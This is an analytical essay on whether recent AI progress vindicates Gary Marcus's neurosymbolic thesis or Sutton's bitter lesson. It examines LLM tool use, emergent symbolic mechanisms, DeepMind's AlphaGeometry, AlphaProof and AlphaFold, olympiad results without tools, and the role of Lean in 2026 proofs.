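Marcus writes that OpenAI "quietly" began connecting LLMs to Python in 2023, and that the field turned to such methods "in desperation" as the returns from scaling diminished. This does not fit the published record well. In 2021, before ChatGPT and before most talk of a slowdown, OpenAI described two relevant systems in public papers. Codex, a language model trained on computer code, wrote programs that the researchers then ran to check. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, learned to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions from what it found.

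In early 2023 Meta published Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It inserted trial calls into ordinary text and trained only on those whose results helped it predict the words that followed. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces reasoning with code interpreters to two other 2023 papers, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Gao and colleagues. OpenAI announced its own Code Interpreter in March 2023, and the subtitle of its later o3 announcement included the phrase "full tool access".

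Marcus is right that the companies did not call any of this neurosymbolic. His complaint that they gave the older tradition no credit is also fair, but it is not evidence that they hid the tools.

### Symbols learned inside the network

The argument about tools builds on an older one about whether networks can learn to manipulate symbols without outside help. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun argued that machines can learn this from experience, as they believe humans do, so people need not hard-code it. They worried that a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck. They also rejected the narrow view, saying that nobody can build human-like intelligence just by scaling up.

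Marcus replied the same year in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He wrote that symbol manipulation could of course be learned, and that in 2001 he had said only that this was unlikely. He argued that how a system acquired an ability is a separate question from how it works now, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". This is his best answer to the second premise of the compatibility argument, because it makes OpenAI's training methods irrelevant to whether o3 is neurosymbolic. He then sorted systems by whether they have symbol manipulation from the start, can acquire it, or cannot. He put the deep learning systems of 2022 among those that apparently cannot, at least not reliably.

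Later studies of how neural networks work internally suggest that Marcus underestimated them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) examined Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a task that Marcus made famous in experiments with infants. Each example has three words in the pattern ABA (such as "lamp, river, lamp") or ABB. After two examples, the model sees the first two words of a third and must supply the last. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

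To find out how, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity on one pattern and inserted it into a run on the other. They identified three groups of components. The first, in the early layers, marks each word by its role, A or B, regardless of which word it is. The second predicts the next role in the sequence, and the third, in the later layers, fetches the word that currently fills that role. Nobody programmed this mechanism, which is close to what Marcus means by variables and bindings.

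In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to find out where such mechanisms come from. They changed the network's internal representation of a role from A to B, or from B to A, and counted how often its answer changed to the one the other rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules to learn, the answer changed only 5% of the time, although the network was answering the questions correctly. With ten rules, it changed 95% of the time. More varied training data had moved the network from a statistical shortcut to something more like a rule. Removing features of the network's design that seemed useful for handling symbols made little difference.

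One of Li and Webb's tests resembles Marcus's 1997 experiment, in which networks that had seen only even numbers could not copy odd ones. Li and Webb trained some networks on data where each word appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with the roles reversed. Networks with a small vocabulary failed because they had learned which word went where, but those with a larger vocabulary succeeded. The failure Marcus found may therefore be due in good part to narrow training data, as his critics long suspected.

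These results are limited evidence, because completing a three-word pattern is much easier than making 255 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and a network that represents a rule can still make mistakes when it applies the rule many times. Marcus can also welcome the results, since he said in 2020 that finding variables and operations in a network would be a victory for symbols too. But they do weaken the case that engineers have to build those variables and operations in.

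### What counts as neurosymbolic

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher whom Marcus quotes in the essay, says an LLM connected to a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, because the interpreter is "a symbolic system of enormous complexity". He considers these definitions universally accepted. By these definitions, o3 is neurosymbolic whenever it runs Python.

Specialists do not all agree that using a code interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus count code interpreters in their main text, but a footnote leaves open whether adding Python is neurosymbolic "in just the same way" as adding a SAT solver. A SAT solver reasons in logic, looking for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula. But Python carries out instructions, which need not involve any reasoning, as when a program draws sixty pieces of fruit.

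De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, offer a formal definition. They start from a stricter sense of the term, in which a system integrates learning with logical reasoning in a principled way. Neurosymbolic inference, on their account, means computing

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical sentence and ω is one possible state of the world. The function l selects the states in which φ holds, and b, usually a neural network, assigns a degree of belief to each state. The integral sums these beliefs over the selected states, weighting each state by m.

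Their running example is the sentence "if happy, then coffee or a publication". Suppose that a network is given a photograph of a mathematics department and outputs probabilities of 0.8 for happiness, 0.5 for coffee and 0.3 for a publication, and that the three are independent. The sentence is false only if happiness occurs with neither coffee nor a publication. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the probability that the sentence is true is 0.72.

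An LLM that calls Python usually does nothing like this. It writes one program and receives one output, with no logical sentence or sum over possible states. One could stretch the definition to cover sampling many programs and adding up the probability of each answer, but most tool calls don't work that way. Even an LLM with a SAT solver fits the definition imperfectly, because a plain solver supplies the logic but doesn't weigh the network's beliefs.

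d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, takes a position in between. He separates integrated systems, which build reasoning into the network's structure or training, from hybrid ones, in which a network and a symbolic component exchange results. He says that an LLM does not become neurosymbolic just because its input and output consist of symbols. An agent that also executes the code it writes does become neurosymbolic, in his view, though he worries about running code whose consequences nobody has formally specified. An LLM with Python is therefore a hybrid but not an integrated system. His own ideal is a cycle in which people extract rules from a network, reason with them and put the results back into it, whereas a tool call leaves the weights unchanged. He also wrote, five months after Marcus's essay, that the leaders of the AI industry had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as mainstream.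 A prominent advocate of the approach thus did not share Marcus's view that it had quietly won.

The choice of definition also affects how to read the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which most respondents thought that human-level AI would need a lot of symbolic AI. If an LLM with Python already meets that requirement, then many supporters of the broad scaling view could agree with them. If the respondents had something like Cyc in mind, they were rejecting the direction the industry has taken. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, considers the whole argument a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she told Nature. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

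### Who retreated?

When the essay appeared, some readers in online forums accused Marcus of swapping a bold thesis for a safe one. They said he had spent years calling LLMs the wrong approach and now claimed to have meant only that LLMs should be able to call a program. Marcus replies by quoting his 2018 paper, in which he had already called for combining neural and symbolic approaches, so he did not invent the hybrid thesis after the fact.

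His 2022 reply to Browning and LeCun is harder to reconcile with the later essay. They had described a hybrid as a hard-coded symbolic module placed on top of a deep learning system. Marcus called this a mischaracterisation and said that everyone in the field knew the job was "not that simple". An LLM with a separate Python interpreter is close to what they described, and in 2025 he presented it as a vindication, though he added that AGI would need much closer integration. His broad claim has not changed, but he now accepts a simpler kind of hybrid as evidence for it.

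Marcus can make the same charge against his critics. In 2015, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote in Nature that operations on large vectors should replace the rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions. In 2020, Hinton said that deep learning would be able to do everything. Leading models now rely on programs that manipulate symbolic expressions by rule for part of their work. Anyone who once thought scale was all you need, and who now says that of course models should use tools, has conceded that the narrow view was wrong. This is Marcus's best rejoinder. It works against those who held the narrow view, but not against Sutton, who published the broad view six years before the essay.

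Both theses become nearly impossible to refute if their supporters define them broadly enough. If any ordinary software around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, no commercial product could count against Marcus. Similarly, a model that learned to consult Cyc would count as a success for scaling if scaling includes anything a model learns with enough computing power. A fairer test would compare general models that choose their own tools with systems whose designers built in symbolic knowledge of the task, and repeat the comparison as computing power grows. Sutton's view predicts that the general models will overtake the specially built systems. If the specially built systems kept their lead, that would be evidence against Sutton and for a stronger form of Marcus's thesis than an LLM with Python can support.

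## Evidence from DeepMind's hybrids and from models without tools

Marcus also relied on DeepMind's systems, which are a better test than Grok 4 because DeepMind has published how they work, often with experiments that remove one part at a time. They help show whether people must build in the symbolic part of a system or whether a network can learn to do without it. The two sides also disagree about whether models without tools are still improving. If such models had stalled in mid-2025, as Marcus believed, symbolic tools would be the natural explanation for any progress since.

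### AlphaGeometry

Geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, often require the solver to add something to the figure. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C, the solver can mark D, the midpoint of BC. The line AD then divides the figure into two triangles with matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. Thinking of D is harder than checking the proof, which is routine.

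AlphaGeometry divides the work in the same way. As Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, a symbolic engine first derives everything it can from the given facts, using fixed geometric rules and algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. If the engine doesn't reach the conclusion, a language model proposes a new point, and the engine tries again with that point added to the figure. These steps repeat until the engine finds a proof or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

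The language model learned without any human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the symbolic engine on them, and traced each result back to the points its proof needed. The points that did not appear in the result itself served as examples of useful additions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved an added point. The symbolic engine therefore generated the language model's training data as well as completing its proofs.

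On 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards, Trinh and colleagues compared the full system with its parts:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, points chosen by human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the trained network, the engine solved 11 more problems than it could alone, which is the kind of result Marcus has in mind. The network's proposals also beat the human-written heuristics, as Sutton would expect. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of the usual search, so the network was choosing its points well.

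Later work made the network look less important. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported a fully symbolic solver that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. It uses Wu's method, a 1970s technique that turns geometry into polynomial equations. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported a system with no neural network that solved 28 of the 30. It favours points with some special property, such as a place where three or more lines cross, but it solved 25 even when it added points at random. Their engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so it can try more points in the same time. They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, which lowers its score to 24.

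These results are awkward for both sides because success on this test required symbols but not the network. AlphaGeometry is therefore better evidence for symbolic geometry than for the hybrid. But the test is small and fairly easy. Users of a Chinese olympiad platform gave its problems an average difficulty rating of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The network matters more on a larger set of problems. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, expressed as 50 tasks. The new engine solved 16 alone and 42 with its language models. Six of the eight failures involved things the system's formal language cannot express, such as inequalities. The other two call for advanced techniques, such as inversion, that nobody had programmed into the engine.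 It could in principle solve them without those techniques, but the proofs would be much longer. This is the weakness Sutton attributes to built-in knowledge.

Chervonyi and colleagues also translated the training data from the formal language into ordinary English. A model trained on the translation solved the same number of problems, so apparently only the engine needs the formal notation. When they asked their models for whole proofs without the engine, most individual steps were sound, but the models couldn't complete a proof. The researchers wrote in February 2025 that language models might eventually manage without tools, but that tools would stay essential until models became faster and stopped hallucinating.

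### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A user enters a tactic, a small program that advances the proof, and Lean shows what remains to be proved. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe turning this process into something like a game. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search program then tries the most promising tactics. Each tactic takes a point off the score, so shorter proofs score better.

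The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. Most of its skill came from the next stage, reinforcement learning on some 80 million formal statements. A Gemini model had produced these by translating about a million problems written in ordinary language, often in several versions. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For the hardest problems, it generates many variants and trains on those before returning to the original.

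At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result and one point short of gold. Two combinatorics problems defeated them. The conditions were easier than a contestant's in some ways:

- Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.
- Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to propose hundreds of candidates. AlphaProof then disproved most of the wrong ones.
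- Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Marcus praised the result at the time but called the human translation "a kind of cheat".

People built Lean and wrote mathlib, the library of formal mathematics from which AlphaProof takes definitions, theorems and ready-made tactics. Lean's rules determine whether a proof is valid but give little guidance on how to find one. AlphaProof learned how to find proofs, and it improved as it used more computing power. It solved 33.2% of past IMO problems outside geometry when each problem got two minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% when each got the equivalent of 500 days on one chip. AlphaProof is clearly a hybrid, as Marcus says, but it also fits Sutton's recipe of search and learning. Its designers supplied less of the method for solving problems than AlphaGeometry's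 designers did, and more of the means of checking the answer.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Marcus's essay lists it with the neurosymbolic systems, but it has no separate engine that reasons with symbols. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the designers of AlphaFold 2 built their knowledge into the structure of the network. One part updates its estimate of how two amino acids are related by using their relations to a third, because distances in real space must fit together as triangles. Another represents each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its calculations remain valid however the whole protein is rotated. Training penalizes impossible chemical bonds. A conventional physics program then adjusts the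 atoms, which removes remaining violations but does not make the prediction more accurate.

Belle and Marcus describe this design as "very much in the spirit of neuro-symbolic modelling", a more cautious claim than the one in the 2025 essay.

AlphaFold 3 dropped much of that design. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the rigid pieces with a network that starts from randomly placed atoms and gradually removes the noise. They also removed the special treatment of rotation and the penalties for impossible bonds. They made these changes partly because rules designed for amino acids do not suit DNA or drug molecules, and partly because they had found that simplifying this part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only slightly. AlphaFold 3 handles many more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 and predicts proteins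 better.

This is a fairly clear case of the bitter lesson, since the network now works without some of the geometry its designers once built in, but it is not a complete one. AlphaFold 3 kept, largely unchanged, the part of the network that compares pairs of amino acids. It also makes mistakes that a strict rule would prevent. Some molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and in one benchmark AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong 4.4% of the time. It sometimes puts two atoms in the same place. To reduce such errors, the researchers generate several predictions and rank them using simple rules that explicitly penalize the faulty ones.

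### The 2025 Olympiad without tools

In July 2025, within days of Marcus's essay, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at that year's IMO. Its experimental model earned 35 points out of 42, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, and three former IMO medallists graded the proofs independently. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model had the same time as human contestants and "no tools or internet", read the official problems, and wrote its proofs in natural language.

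Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-level result two days later. A version of Gemini worked in natural language from the official problems to finished proofs, within the contest's time limit. It didn't need experts to translate the problems, as in 2024, or days of computation. Working in natural language means the proofs weren't written in Lean, but a model could still run a Python program along the way. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence because OpenAI explicitly excluded tools.

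A general model without tools thus scored seven points more than DeepMind's specialised hybrids had the year before, though on different problems. As recently as February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved none of the 50 geometry tasks in their comparison. Grok 4 and o3, the models in Marcus's title, did not reach bronze on the 2025 problems, according to The Decoder (2025). The same article reports that, according to OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, the winning model had received very little IMO-specific training.

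In 2024 Marcus argued that LLMs are inherently unable to check their own work, so people must either abandon them or make them components of larger systems. That is hard to reconcile with a text-only model writing several correct olympiad proofs. At least at this level of mathematics, a model can solve problems without using a symbolic tool while it works.

Marcus could still reply that symbolic systems may have contributed during training, as they did for AlphaGeometry, whose network learned only from examples produced by a symbolic engine. If OpenAI used similar data, or rewarded proofs that Lean had checked, then part of its model's skill came from symbolic systems. But the model would have kept that skill without those systems, so it wouldn't need an interpreter to reason. The result doesn't support the narrow scaling view either, because OpenAI credited advances in reinforcement learning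 and heavy use of computing power during reasoning, rather than pretraining alone.

AI systems have since achieved perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. Those scores are not evidence for either side unless it is known whether the systems used Lean, Python or no tools.

### Humanity's Last Exam after Grok 4

Models without tools have since scored above the plateau of about 25% that Marcus saw in Grok 4's results. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on the same exam without tools and 45.8% with search and code execution. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 21.6% without tools and 26.9% with them.

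These figures let us compare successive models, as the cause claim requires. Between the two versions of Gemini, the score rose by 18.9 points with tools and by 15.9 without them, so most of the improvement appeared even without tools. The comparison is rough, since the tools may have changed between versions, but only a large error would reverse the conclusion.

It is less clear whether tools are becoming less important. Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 points from them, which is less than Grok 4's 13.2 but more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.3. Tools remained useful as the network improved, so the claim that they help still holds, even though performance without them did not plateau. That improvement cannot be attributed to pretraining alone, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may also have contributed.

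### Lean in the proofs of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving famous open problems, and the argument had moved to what role Lean played. Lean can check a proof after a model has found it, which makes the result more certain but doesn't help the model find it. Lean can also be part of the search, as in AlphaProof, which runs each attempted step through Lean. A company can also use Lean in training, by rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts. Only the last two uses would make Lean a cause of the model's ability.

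OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, appears to have been checked in Lean after it was found. OpenAI says its models found the proof on 18 October and a Lean version followed the next day. These dates suggest that the proof did not depend on being written in Lean, but the model may have tested smaller steps in Lean first or been trained with it.

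Marcus had raised the same question about an earlier batch of OpenAI's results, released on 6 October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he asked whether the model had produced its proofs in one go, with Lean verifying them afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. OpenAI had not disclosed this, the failure rate or the training method. As he concluded, outsiders could not tell whether the system was a real step towards AGI or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data.

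Lean had a larger role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, after months of work with Claude. Marcus (2026) writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that the work relied heavily on Lean and on mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He does not say how much of this reliance was in the search for the proof and how much was in the final check. But the proof runs to 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician about 20 years of full-time work to read at ten minutes a page. A mechanical check is therefore indispensable, even if Lean had no part in the discovery.

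Marcus calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will generalise, because in his view it depended on conditions that few other fields share. Alpöge guided the work throughout, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. He adds that a computer can verify a proof far more easily than a medical treatment or a business plan, and that mathlib is of little use outside mathematics.

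The 2025 IMO results weaken this argument somewhat, because those models wrote correct proofs without formal verification while they worked. AlphaFold also weakens it, because biology has no equivalent of Lean, yet the network could learn from roughly 100,000 protein structures already determined by experiment. Reliable feedback, such as measurements in biology or tests in software, may therefore matter more than formal proof. Marcus's doubt is more persuasive for tasks such as business strategy, where results arrive late and have many possible causes.

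He also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, as a feat of special-purpose brute force that led to little else. Sutton cites the same match as an early success for general methods. The comparison fits Lean and mathlib better than it fits Claude, which also writes software and answers questions about law or medicine. Researchers could use the same model to repeat the achievement in another field, but they would need a substitute for the checker and for the library that mathematicians spent years writing.
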